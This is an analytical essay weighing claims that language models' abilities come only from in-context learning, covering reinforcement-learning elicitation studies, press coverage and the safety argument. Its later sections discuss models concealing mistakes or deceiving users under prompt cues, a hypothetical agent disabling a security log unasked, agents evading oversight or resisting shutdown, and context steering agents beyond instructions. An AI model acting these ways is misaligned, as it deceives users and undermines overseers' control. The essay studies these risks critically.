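In ARC-AGI-3, the model's examples are the record of its own moves and their results. The model has to decide which moves are worth trying, and no human picks out the relevant pattern for it. Bonial and colleagues write that models using in-context learning can never gain agency, because what they do is limited to examples a user provides. That description does not fit a model that gathers its own examples. One could still call this in-context learning, since the weights do not change, but the term would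 then cover much of what a person does when learning a new game in an afternoon.

### Whether the account can fail

Bonial and colleagues say their account is incomplete if a model keeps performing at the level of applying when adversarial changes to the context "explicitly rule out training priors". They report that existing results support their predictions and include no such case.

Stating a falsifier in advance is good practice, and few writers on either side have done it. This one is hard to use because every task in a language draws on some priors. A model that adds in base 9 relies on knowing digits, carrying and English. If all such knowledge counts as a training prior, no prompt can rule priors out, and people would fail the same test. If only close practice on the same task counts, the invented idiom already meets the condition, as do the random rules that Breslow and colleagues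 tested. Bonial and colleagues would count success with the idiom as understanding, but they would then have to fix that classification before the results are known.

An appendix to their paper makes the difficulty worse by stating that nobody can test for applying unless a success can't be attributed to memory or context-directed extrapolation. A success would therefore count against context-directed extrapolation only after someone had ruled it out as the cause. That can't be done without an independent way to recognise extrapolation, such as a measurement inside the model.

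The restriction to text-only models removes further candidates, including the code-writing GPT-4 and every result on ARC-AGI-3. Bonial and colleagues have a fair reason for it, since feedback, memory and explicit computation can change what a system can do. But it also means that the account, offered partly to calm fears about AI, has little bearing on agents, which prompt many of those fears.

Researchers would need to specify a usable version of the test in advance. They would choose a released text-only model and write a new set of rules after its training ended. They would give the model the rules without examples and test people on the ordinary and altered versions. They would also set a margin, for example that the account fails unless the model's score drops by over 20 points more than the human score. The GPT-4 of 2023 would very probably have behaved on such a test as Bonial and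 colleagues expect. The main evidence they cite on altered tasks still dates from 2023, so it can't show whether the models of late 2026 would do the same.

### What counts as reasoning

Much of the disagreement would remain even if everyone accepted the same scores, because the researchers use different criteria for reasoning. Lu and colleagues ask where an ability came from, and they exclude anything a model does by using examples. Wu and colleagues ask how well a skill transfers when conditions change, so for them a model can reason to a degree. Yang and colleagues looked for a process inside the network and found attention heads that work with abstract variables. Xu and colleagues ask whether a model builds structure from its prompt and depends on it. They test this by removing that structure from the model's internal activity and checking whether the right word becomes less likely.

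Suppose a model sees three pairs of grids and correctly completes a fourth. Three research groups could agree on that result but assess it differently. Lu and colleagues would call it in-context learning, not emergent reasoning. Wu and colleagues would test the same rule under changed conditions before deciding how general the skill was, and Yang and colleagues would look for the attention heads that produced the answer.

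The claim that models do "just in-context learning" therefore depends on how "emergent" is defined. Under the definition that Lu and colleagues use, no score on a test with examples could count as emergent reasoning, however difficult or unfamiliar the test. That is a legitimate use of the word, but it doesn't establish any limit on what a model can do with examples. Finding such limits requires experiments like those on base 9 and LittleLearner, and the results hold only for the models tested.

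## What reinforcement learning adds to a base model

Lu and colleagues released their experiments in 2023, before developers widely used reinforcement learning to train models to write out long reasoning before answering. Berti and colleagues question whether those experiments are still relevant, given newer systems. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong school pupils, OpenAI's o1 scored 83.3%, while the earlier GPT-4o scored 13.4%. Berti and colleagues attribute such gains to more reinforcement learning after pretraining and more computation per answer.

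The objection mixes up whether Lu and colleagues were right about the models they tested with whether they were right to expect that larger models would still lack complex reasoning. The first question does not depend on o1's score.

Read strictly, their forecast was about size alone, and o1 also had new training. Its success would count against the forecast only if pretraining at scale had already produced the ability to reason and reinforcement learning brought it out. If reinforcement learning supplied the ability, the forecast stands but has little bearing on the models people now use.

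Scores for finished systems cannot show which of these happened, because those systems may differ from older models in pretraining as well as later training. Researchers have looked for the source of the gains by comparing smaller open models before and after reinforcement learning.

### Learning from checked attempts

In the usual method, the model writes several answers to a problem, and a program checks each one by comparing its final answer with the known solution or by running its code. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely and the others less likely. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, compares each attempt's reward with the average for its group. If two attempts out of eight receive a reward of 1 and the rest receive 0, the average is 0.25. In the simplest version, the two successes then count for +0.75 each and the six failures for −0.25 each.

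If all eight attempts fail, each one's score equals the group average, and the model learns nothing from them. This is the main reason to think that reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a base model already does at least occasionally.

### Pass@k

To find out what a model does occasionally, researchers let it try many times. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

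pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem on 1% of its attempts has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts and a 92% chance in 256. Researchers don't know the model's true success rate, so they collect n attempts, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random selection of k attempts includes a correct one. This estimate, called pass@k, is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 2 correct answers out of 10, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%.

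Reinforcement learning can raise pass@1 and lower pass@k at the same time. The table shows an invented case with two problems.

| | Success rate on problem A | Success rate on problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 2% | 6% | 99.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The model trained with reinforcement learning is far more useful to someone who asks once, but the base model can solve more problems for someone who can ask hundreds of times and recognise a correct answer.

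### Better odds or a longer reach

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found much the same pattern in real models. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. In one experiment, they trained the 7-billion-parameter base version of Qwen2.5 on 2,000 competition problems and tracked its progress.

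| Qwen2.5 7B | Held-out competition problems, pass@1 | The same, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | The same, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| After 150 training steps | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| After 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| After 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Reinforcement learning nearly tripled the model's chance of solving a held-out problem on the first attempt, but the share of these problems it could solve within 256 attempts fell by 5 percentage points. Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes correct answers more likely without extending the range of problems a model can solve, and often narrows it.

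Their evidence that reinforcement learning improves a model's odds of solving a problem is stronger than their evidence that it narrows the range of problems the model can solve. When they compared six training algorithms, three scored very slightly above the base model on the held-out problems with 256 attempts, and all six did on MATH500. The table shows clear losses only with longer training. On the 2024 AIME, one trained model solved 19 problems, all of which were among the 23 its base model solved. On a selection of programming problems, however, the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model never solved.

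These experiments are also relevant to the evaluation claim, because Yue and colleagues deliberately left examples out of the prompts. The base models often wrote badly formatted or meaningless replies, but with enough attempts they also solved hard problems. Bonial and colleagues still maintain in 2026 that base models can go beyond the most likely next token only when the prompt contains examples. That is hard to reconcile with Qwen2.5's score of 34.5% on MATH500 at the first attempt. A defender of the claim could reply that the prompt included an instruction to reason step by step, and that a recent base model's pretraining data may have included many such instructions.

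The developers' report on a newer base model, *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), explains that examples can even restrict how long a model reasons about harder problems. The developers therefore test those problems without examples and count a problem as solved if any of many attempts succeeds. They report that this method also works well for recent base models from the Qwen and Nemotron families, which can solve difficult tasks without examples, though not often.

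### Lucky guesses

A high pass@k can come from guessing. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would produce the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues sampled up to 1,024 answers to each AIME problem, so their raw AIME scores are weak evidence. Programming results are stronger evidence, because code that passes a full set of tests is very unlikely to be a guess.

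To deal with the problem, the researchers removed AIME questions that the model sometimes got right without any working, then read the solutions to the hardest remaining ones. The base model had solved seven of these. One case was unclear, but the researchers found at least one valid solution for five of the other six. They also found at least one for 24 of the 25 hardest school maths problems in GSM8K.

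One of the printed solutions shows how loosely "valid" can be applied. Asked how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain items, the base model first got a negative number, noticed that this was impossible, and started again. It then reached the right answer, 73, through two errors that cancel out. It added up the four groups of owners as 1,924 instead of 2,024, and then subtracted 805 instead of 905. The equation was right and the model noticed its earlier mistake, so this was more than a guess, but a strict marker would not have given it full credit.

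### Tasks on which the base model never succeeds

If reinforcement learning only raises the odds of answers that the base model can already produce, it should fail on tasks that the base model never solves. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports a training method that succeeded on such tasks. The researchers first rewarded a model for the share of tests that its answer passed, so it could learn even when no answer passed them all. They then rewarded only complete success. For about 450 steps, the model succeeded less than 1% of the time, and then it suddenly found the key strategy. By the end, its pass@k had risen by nearly 100 percentage points. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues, against Yue and colleagues, that training can give a model abilities that its base model lacks.

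In such experiments, "never" means only that the model failed every attempt sampled. A model that succeeds on average once in 1,000 attempts will fail all 256 attempts about 77% of the time. Sampling alone therefore cannot distinguish an absent ability from a very rare one, and the difference between adding an ability and eliciting it becomes partly a matter of degree.

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured how rare a behavior can be in the training data before reinforcement learning fails to reinforce it. They trained small models from scratch on 9 million text games, so they knew exactly what the training data contained. In a typical game, a key usually opens a chest but sometimes jams. In a few games, the lock has changed and only a hammer works. After two failures with the key, the hammer is the better choice. The researchers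 varied how often players in the training games switched to the hammer at that point.

When the switch appeared in 1 of 23 such decisions, 9 out of 10 reinforcement learning runs learned it, provided the groups of attempts were small. When it appeared in 1 of 232 or fewer, none of 90 runs did. In those runs, training reduced the small probability that the base model gave to the hammer by between a quarter and a half. This is the narrowing that Yue and colleagues describe, and it happens because the model keeps earning rewards with the key and hardly ever tries the hammer.

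With four or eight times as much training, however, 15 out of 20 runs learned the switch that had appeared in 1 of 232 decisions. Whether a run learned it depended on the number of groups in which at least one attempt used the hammer and won. Runs had a 50% chance of learning the switch when they could expect about 35 such groups, and a 90% chance when they could expect about 80.

The expected number of groups containing a success is the number of groups multiplied by pass@k, where k is the group size. If a strategy works on 1% of attempts, about 8% of groups of eight will contain a success, so about 450 groups are needed to get 35 that do. If the strategy works once in 10,000 attempts, about 44,000 groups are needed. The figure of 35 applies to these small models and this training method. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that it changed when they changed the method or the model's size.

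The same arithmetic may also explain why Qwen2.5 lost some of its rarer successes. Training ran for 450 steps with 128 problems each, so each of the 2,000 training problems came up about 29 times. A problem that the model solved on 1% of attempts would have produced a success in about two of those 29 groups of attempts. Training had little chance to strengthen that solution unless it had something in common with the solutions to other problems.

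Reinforcement learning can produce a behaviour in a situation where the model never practised it, as long as the general strategy succeeds often enough elsewhere. In the game experiments, most runs learned to switch tools for all nine of the tested rules or for none. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool for a particular rule during training, yet its probability of switching on that rule rose by 93 percentage points. The largest of these models had only 85 million parameters, so it is not yet known whether the count also predicts the outcome of long training runs on full-size models.

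The effect of reinforcement learning depends on the reward as well as the amount of training. Berti and colleagues describe experiments by Ye and others (2025), who rewarded models both for correct answers and for longer answers with explicit steps. Several models began to backtrack and check their own work. When the researchers rewarded only correctness, this behavior appeared in just one of the combinations of model and subject they tried.

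### Getting more from a base model by sampling

A direct way to test whether a base model already has an ability is to sample its answers differently without changing its weights. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, did this by favouring whole answers that have a high probability under the model. Their method raises each answer's probability to a power, here the fourth, and then rescales the results.

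This differs from low-temperature sampling, a common practice that favors likely tokens more strongly at each step. The new method avoids openings that look promising but lead only to unlikely answers. Suppose a solution can open in two ways. Opening A leads to one answer with a probability of 0.4, and opening B leads to three different answers with a probability of 0.2 each. B is the likelier opening, at 0.6 to 0.4, and low-temperature sampling with the same exponent of 4 chooses it 84% of the time. The new method compares whole answers, which gives 0.4⁴ = 0.0256 for A and 3 × 0.2⁴ = 0.0048 for B, so it chooses A 84% of the time.

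Listing every possible answer is infeasible, so the method approximates. The model writes a passage, then rewrites everything after a randomly chosen point. The method keeps the new version or the old one according to their probabilities, without using any information about whether either answer is correct.

| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Competition maths (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Science questions with four options (GPQA) |
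|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low-temperature sampling | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Karan and Du's method | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| Reinforcement learning on maths problems | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

On the science questions, ordinary sampling scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, so a tester using the usual standard might have concluded that the model could not do the task. Better sampling of the same model nearly matched reinforcement learning. Low-temperature sampling, an ordinary setting that requires no extra computation, accounts for most of the improvement in all three columns. Karan and Du's method generates about nine times as many tokens on the maths problems. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) proposes using the model's uncertainty to guide sampling.

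Karan and Du report identical base scores on programming and science for two different Qwen models, which may be a copying mistake. Their programming comparison also favours their method, because the model trained with reinforcement learning was trained only on maths problems. That model was also small and its training modest, so the results do not show that sampling could bring the base version of a frontier model close to the finished system.

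### Knowing when to use a step

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, looked inside models for what training had changed. They call a model trained to reason at length a "thinking model", and they tried to turn its base model into something equivalent without changing any weights:

1. They sorted the sentences in the thinking model's working into between 5 and 15 kinds of step, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal.
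2. For each kind, they found a direction in the base model's internal activity that makes it take such a step.
3. While the base model wrote an answer, the thinking model processed the same text. Where the two would have chosen different tokens, the thinking model's activity determined which kind of step was due, and the researchers pushed the base model in the matching direction.

They then measured how far steering closed the performance gap between the two models. On MATH500, for example, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored 61.1%, its thinking version scored 95.8%, and the steered base model scored 81.8%, so steering closed about 60% of the gap.

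| Thinking model | GSM8K | MATH500 | Other competition problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, 0.5 billion parameters | 83% | 95% | 107% |
| Reinforcement learning, 1.5 billion | 71% | 83% | 88% |
| Reinforcement learning, 7 billion | 88% | 50% | 49% |
| Reinforcement learning, 32 billion | 94% | 60% | 49% |
| Trained on a stronger model's working, 32 billion | 32% | 15% | 13% |
| Both kinds of training, 32 billion | 29% | 14% | 16% |

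For models trained by reinforcement learning alone, steering closed 76% of the gap on average, although it affected only about 5 to 12% of the tokens. Steering in random directions instead made the base model perform worse. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that the base models could already carry out the steps and that reinforcement learning mainly taught them when to do so.

The results by model size fit this conclusion less well than the average does. On the two sets of competition problems, steering closed at least 83% of the gap for the two smaller models but only 49 to 60% for the two larger ones. Either reinforcement learning added more to the larger models, or a handful of steering directions is too crude to capture what those models could already do. The steered model also relied on the thinking model to choose when to steer and toward which kind of step. Choosing when to check a result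 or change approach is a large part of what people mean by reasoning, so if a model has to learn this from training, the training adds a substantial ability.

Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's written reasoning, gives a different result. Steering closed only 11% of the gap on average for distilled models. This suggests that they had learned steps their base models lacked, though Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their method may work less well on such models. Yue and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from the models' answers alone, finding that a distilled 7-billion-parameter model outperformed its base model however many attempts both had.

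### What this means for limits found in base models

To the extent that reinforcement learning elicits existing abilities, base models can do more than a single answer to a simple prompt shows. The evaluation claim is then weaker evidence of what a model cannot do. This also counts against the forecast by Lu and colleagues, because the reasoning would then have come from pretraining. Distillation and longer or better designed reinforcement learning also seem to add abilities. In those cases, the limits researchers find in a base model do not carry over to the models developers build from it. Developers often combine these kinds of training, so training may have elicited some of a finished model's abilities and added others.

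Bonial and colleagues do not count success on a task as evidence of advanced reasoning if the model was trained on that task. This criterion lets them discount much of what reinforcement learning achieves in mathematics, but it is harder to apply to a base model that solves the same problems with better sampling.

The evidence for elicitation doesn't show that the models Lu and colleagues tested had hidden reasoning ability, because it comes mostly from Qwen models, which are newer and had different pretraining. Running pass@k on the original tasks wouldn't settle the matter, because many of them are multiple-choice. With five options, a model that only guesses has an 89% chance of being right at least once in ten attempts. Researchers would need to make versions of the tasks that require written solutions, sample the old base models many times, and check the reasoning in the answers.

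## The argument from in-context learning to safety

Lu and colleagues write on their study's project page that people can deploy language models "without concerns regarding latent hazardous abilities and the prospect of an existential threat", meaning a threat to humanity's survival. The experiments alone do not establish this conclusion, which also depends on assumptions about what would make a model dangerous and how far a prompt controls what the model does.

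### The announcement of August 2024

The University of Bath (2024) brought the argument to the public in a press release when the study appeared in conference proceedings. The university said that language models cannot learn independently or acquire new skills, and that they remain "inherently controllable, predictable and safe". It said developers could therefore keep deploying them without safety concerns, although people could still misuse them.

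Harish Tayyar Madabushi, a computer scientist at Bath and co-author of the study, wanted to answer the fear that, as models grow, they might solve problems nobody can currently predict and so acquire hazardous abilities such as reasoning and planning. He said there was no valid reason to fear that a model would "go away and do something completely unexpected, innovative and potentially dangerous".

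Iryna Gurevych, who led the research at the Technical University of Darmstadt, cautioned in the same release that the results "do not mean that AI is not a threat at all". She said the evidence does not support the supposed emergence of complex thinking skills associated with specific threats, and that researchers should turn to other risks, such as fake news. Tayyar Madabushi went further and said the tests had clearly demonstrated that such skills were absent. Gurevych's statement requires only that the tests found no such skills, while Tayyar Madabushi's also requires that the tests would probably have detected them if they existed.

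Gurevych also said the results show "we can control the learning process of LLMs very well after all". The experiments varied the prompts given to trained models, so they are evidence about steering a model's answers, not about controlling what it learns in training.

Other versions of the announcement were more cautious. In the title of its notice, *LLMs* (2024), TU Darmstadt described independent, complex thinking as "not (yet) possible". Lu and colleagues ended the abstract of their 2023 preprint by claiming that the findings alleviated safety concerns. The published abstract ends with a warning against overestimating what models can do and does not mention safety.

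The British government cited the preprint in a discussion paper for the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The story spread widely in August 2024. The Engineer's *New study says AI poses no existential threat to humanity* put the reassuring claim in its headline and Gurevych's qualification in the text. The *Frankfurter Rundschau* put both in its headline, which TU Darmstadt's *ChatGPT & co. are dumber than expected* (2024) translates as "dumber than expected – but still a threat".

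Tayyar Madabushi used the result to argue in the press release that it is premature to pass regulations based on perceived existential threats, and that talk of such threats hinders adoption and distracts from real problems. In *Large language models are not an existential threat to humanity*, Tayyar Madabushi (2025) calls the spread of fake news and propaganda the most pressing danger, because a model can write it in perfect English at almost no cost. He suggests that social platforms could show a post to fewer people unless verified sources back it up, but acknowledges that this raises free speech problems. He opposes banning the models because they help people who write in a second language. He accepts that a completely different technology might one day pose an existential threat, though he sees no sign of one.

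### The steps of the argument

The project page and the press release contain the parts of an argument without setting it out in order. It can be reconstructed as three premises, an assumption that connects them to danger, and a conclusion:

1. Language models would threaten humanity only through hazardous abilities, such as autonomous reasoning and planning, that appear without anyone having trained the models for them.
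2. Apart from command of language, the abilities that seemed to emerge come from in-context learning and memory, so no reasoning has emerged.
3. In-context learning does what the examples or instructions in the prompt specify, so the user controls it.
4. In-context learning improves predictably with size, and greater size alone is unlikely to produce reasoning.
5. Therefore language models hold no latent hazardous abilities, and people can deploy them without fearing an existential threat.

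Step 1 is the connecting assumption, which Lu and colleagues present as a description of what people fear. The conclusion follows only if a model cannot become dangerous in any other way, but a developer could, for example, deliberately train a model to plan. An ability acquired this way is not emergent in Lu and colleagues' sense, so steps 2 and 4 do not cover it. Developers now deliberately use reinforcement learning to improve reasoning, which makes this gap much more important than it was in 2023.

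Step 2 combines the evaluation and mechanism claims, and step 4 is the predictability claim with a forecast added. Step 3 is new. Tayyar Madabushi defends it by asking what it means to complete a task from examples. He argues that a model needs explicit and clear instructions for all but the most obvious tasks, and that a system that depends on such instructions lacks autonomy.

This shows that a model needs instructions to succeed, but not that it will do only what they ask. For example, Lu and colleagues attribute invented facts to vague prompts, but a user who writes a vague prompt has not asked for a false statement. Step 3 conflates what a prompt causes with what a user requests.

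### Three meanings of "latent"

Calling a capability "latent" can mean that it is hidden, unrequested or unforeseen. Lu and colleagues mostly use the word alongside "unpredictable" without separating these meanings, and different steps of their argument are relevant to each.

| Kind of capability | Meaning | Invented example | Relevant step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | The model can do it, but ordinary tests do not show it. | A model answers a question about a toxin badly in a standard test and correctly with a better prompt. | 2 |
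| Unrequested | The model does it although nobody asked. | Asked to make a program faster, a model also switches off the program's security log. | 3 |
| Unforeseen | Before training, nobody expected the model to have it. | A new model finds flaws in software that every earlier model missed. | 4 |

A capability can belong to one of these kinds and not the others. Three-digit addition was hard to predict from the smaller GPT-3 models, but the largest one added numbers when a user asked it to. A developer may know that a model can delete files and still be surprised when it deletes some without being asked.

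*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines a capability as latent if prompting or steering can bring it out, and absent if the model would need training to acquire it. By this definition, anything a base model can do only with examples in the prompt is a latent capability. So if step 2 is true, base models have many hidden capabilities.

The same paper counts a capability as present if the average score, over a range of questions and prompts, stays well above a baseline even when the wording changes slightly. An average is a reasonable measure of how useful a model is, but it can mislead when the aim is to test whether a model is dangerous. Suppose a model scores 90% on a four-option multiple-choice test with one prompt in ten and guesses with the other nine. Its average is 31.5%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, but someone who finds the prompt that works can get 90%.

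For unrequested capabilities, the relevant measure is how often a model does something rather than whether it can. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) takes this distinction from Shevlane and others (2023), who separate tests of dangerous capabilities from tests of a system's tendency to use them harmfully. Showing that a system can complete a task provides little evidence about when it will attempt it. Lu and colleagues scored models on whether they answered 22 kinds of question correctly, which provides almost no evidence for or against such tendencies.

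*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) reports that people often discover unexpected capabilities only after a system is in use. Anyone defending step 4 would have to explain why this keeps happening if in-context learning grows so predictably. One explanation is that a smooth improvement in average performance doesn't show which tasks a model will become able to do, as the ten-step task illustrated.

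### Explaining an ability does not limit it

Even if in-context learning explains what models can do, it does not follow that they can do less than people thought. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) describe a closely related mistake, the "Redescription Fallacy", which is to argue that a system cannot have some cognitive capacity because its workings can be described in less impressive terms. By that reasoning, a piano could not produce harmony, since it is a collection of hammers striking strings. To support the conclusion, a critic needs evidence that a system fitting the description cannot have the capacity.

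*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) sets two conditions for explaining away an apparent mental capacity. The deflationary explanation has to compete with the one that attributes the capacity, so that accepting the first means rejecting the second, and it has to be the better of the two. The paper is about whether language models have minds, but the conditions also apply to reasoning.

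The two explanations may not compete. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that predicting the next token after "2 + 2 =" is an arithmetic task, and that completing a syllogism about Socrates is a logical one. Saying that a model only predicts the next token therefore doesn't explain how it does so. The same is true of saying that it only continues the pattern in the prompt, because continuing a series of solved puzzles correctly may require solving the next puzzle.

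Lu and colleagues argue that their explanation is better because it is simpler. Grzankowski and colleagues reply to arguments of this type that simplicity decides between two explanations only when they are otherwise equal. They also object that many deflationary explanations make no predictions and only reinterpret results afterwards. Lu and colleagues' theory avoids this second objection, since they tested its prediction about how base models perform without examples. But the theory does not explain how a model performs a task once it has identified it.

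Bonial and colleagues can answer the charge of redescription with their argument that the examples and the pretraining data limit what in-context learning can do. This is the right type of reply because experiments can test for such a limit.

Even if the limit is real, it would not keep a model harmless. Web text contains a great deal about software flaws, poisons and fraud. A working attack on a computer can do as much harm if the model extrapolated it from thousands of published ones as if the model reasoned its way to it. The safety claim holds only if every seriously harmful task is beyond the limit, and nothing in the theory implies that.

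### Capabilities that a prompt unlocks

One early reader of the preprint concluded that its findings, if correct, should increase concern. If prompting brings out most of a large model's abilities, anyone who can write a prompt can use them without expertise in training models or expensive hardware. Existing models may also have many more abilities that nobody has yet found the prompts for.

One of the study's authors replied that the paper was about existential threats from latent hazardous abilities. The author said the results give no reason to think models plan or reason beyond what their prompts require. In the author's view, tasks a model solves through prompting are not really emergent, and the same will be true of any new task people discover a model can do.

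The reply addresses unrequested behaviour, but the objection was about hidden capabilities that a user could deliberately draw out. The reply also makes the word "emergent" useless for judging danger. If someone found a prompt that made a model design a pathogen, Lu and colleagues could correctly say that the ability had not emerged under their definition, but it would be just as dangerous.

Lu and colleagues call misinformation a significant danger, and the University of Bath mentioned a heightened risk of fraud. But they treat misuse as a separate problem that remains once the existential threat has been ruled out, and their examples involve fluent writing. The in-context learning explanation does not limit misuse to fluent writing. How much harm a user can do depends on which tasks prompts can get a model to perform, and the theory sets no upper limit on how harmful those tasks may be.

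*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues that restricting access to a model is a reasonable precaution if developers cannot tell what users will get out of it. The paper recommends that developers publish each test result as a lower bound, along with the methods they used to bring the capability out. It also calls for thorough testing before a developer releases a model's weights, since the developer cannot monitor or control the model afterwards. These safety measures make sense if Lu and colleagues are right about prompts.

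### What a failed test shows

Step 2 relies on base models failing when they receive only a question. Grzankowski and colleagues explain why such failures are weak evidence, using the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence (the underlying ability) and performance (what someone does on a given occasion). People asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark readily answer "two", even though they know that the Ark was Noah's, so a wrong answer doesn't show that they lack the knowledge.

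A language model can fail at a task for reasons other than lacking the relevant ability. For a long time, some models miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry". A model receives the word as a few tokens, perhaps "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than as individual letters, so the mistake is better evidence of how its input is encoded than of whether it can count. Grzankowski and colleagues do not dismiss such failures, but they ask that nobody infer a missing ability while another explanation is just as good.

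Evaluators have reached a similar position from experience. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, cites Apollo Research's observation that models which fail without examples or tools often succeed with better support. On this view, a claim about a model's capabilities is really about the test set-up if it leaves out how the testers elicited them.

A model's failure on a test for a dangerous ability is more reassuring when the test rarely misses that ability. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has the ability, and that a model without it never passes the test. If bare questions reveal the ability in only one in ten models that have it, a failure lowers the probability from 20% to about 18%. If a test with good prompts and tools reveals it in nine out of ten, a failure lowers the probability to about 2%.

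Lu and colleagues reply that only tests without examples show what a model is inherently capable of. That may be a sensible way to study emergence, but inherent ability matters less for safety, because people who deploy or attack a system can use examples, tools and anything else that works.

Tayyar Madabushi also argues that policy should not focus on hypothetical risks for which there is no evidence. He is right that critics cannot treat a weak test as proof of danger. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* concedes that gaps in evaluation create uncertainty without showing that a dangerous hidden capability exists. But the study's claim that models are inherently safe carries its own burden of proof, and uncertainty is a poor basis for it.

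### When the user did not write the context

According to step 3, the user has control because the user writes the prompt. But an agent is a model that works in a loop with tools such as a web browser or a command line, and its user writes only the beginning of the context. The rest consists of tool results, web pages, messages from other programs, and the model's own plans and notes.

Suppose a user gives an agent a 200-token instruction, and the agent then takes 50 steps that each add 1,000 tokens. By the end, the user's words make up 0.4% of the context. Developers can train a model to give those words extra weight, so they may still have a large influence. But if examples and instructions in the context direct a model, as Lu and colleagues hold, text from other sources can direct it too. The model might write a bad plan at step 10 and follow it for the next 40 steps. Those actions would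 all depend on the context, as the theory requires, even though the user chose none of them.

The authors have responded by narrowing the theory's scope, and the 2026 paper by Bonial and colleagues leaves out agents. They present this limit as useful because it helps show where questions about safety belong. Their claim that models that learn in context lack agency therefore does not extend to the systems whose agency is most in question.

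Their practical advice has become more cautious too. They recommend that organisations using language models identify settings where a small change of context could cause the model to make mistakes, retest when the context changes, and keep a person involved in high-impact decisions. This advice is sound, but it is hard to reconcile with the earlier assurance that people can deploy these models without concern about latent hazards.

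### Deception as a response to the prompt

Some experimenters have reported that models deceive their users or act strategically against them. Bonial and colleagues argue that many such behaviours arise because prompts activate particular patterns from training, so there is less need to attribute intent to the model. If a prompt describes an employee under pressure who has something to hide, a model may continue the story the way such stories usually go. A co-author of the 2024 study has similarly attributed a reported case of deception to careful prompt engineering.

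This is a reasonable objection to treating a staged experiment as proof that a model has aims of its own, but it does much less to show that the model is safe. A customer can lose money because a model concealed an error, whether or not the model intended anything. The risk therefore depends on how often ordinary use contains the same cues as the experiment. If one conversation in 100,000 contained them, a service with 10 million conversations a day would have 100 such conversations daily.

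The user in these cases does not ask for deception either. A manager who writes that a deadline is urgent and that mistakes will have consequences may intend this as an instruction to be careful. If the model responds by hiding its mistakes, the prompt explains the behaviour, but the manager did not control it. Bonial and colleagues also write only that "many" strategic behaviours arise this way, so some may arise differently.

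### What the premises support

If steps 2 to 4 hold for a text-only model that no one has trained to plan, the model would be unlikely to form and pursue a plan of its own when given an ordinary request. Developers would also have some warning of what the next, larger model could do. This is a useful argument against the idea that a chatbot might suddenly develop hostile intentions, but it does not address misuse, hidden capabilities, agents, or abilities that developers train on purpose.

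Lu and colleagues' conclusion about existential threats could still be true of present systems for other reasons. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's judgement that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. They would first have to become much better at planning over long periods, evading oversight and resisting shutdown. Axios adds that AI agents have recently acted autonomously and maliciously. The report's judgement is reassuring only as long as systems stay weak in those skills, and Lu and colleagues wanted a reason that would also hold for larger models.

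The safety claim depends most on step 3, user control, and far less on whether models reason. Even if step 2 is false and large models do reason, the fear of a model acting on its own is unfounded as long as they reason only in the service of what users ask. And even if step 2 is true and models have only memory, language and in-context learning, the fear is justified if the context can lead them to harmful actions that nobody requested.

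Step 3 is also the premise with the least evidence. Over 1,000 experiments tested whether models could solve tasks with and without help, but none measured whether a model would go beyond its instructions. To test that, researchers would have to give models ordinary requests, along with the tools and opportunities to exceed them, and count how often the models did so.

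## What capability evaluations and incidents show about latent capabilities

Lu and colleagues scored models on short questions, so their experiments could not show what a model does with tools and hours of working time. Evaluators now test this, mostly in computer security, where it is easy to check whether an attack worked. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023, has published much of this work. This section uses its results and several incidents from the summer of 2026 to check whether the safety claim holds for hidden, unrequested and unforeseen capabilities, in turn.

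### The same model with more room to work

An AI agent keeps working until it succeeds, gives up or reaches a limit the testers set, often on the total number of tokens. Raising the limit changes neither the model's weights nor the task. If the model then solves a task it had failed, the earlier failure came from the test conditions.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) let models use up to 50 million tokens per attempt at a hacking task. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An average run at the higher limit cost around $10, which would not deter an attacker. Older models had gained less from a higher limit because they tended to lose track of their work or fail to recover from mistakes.

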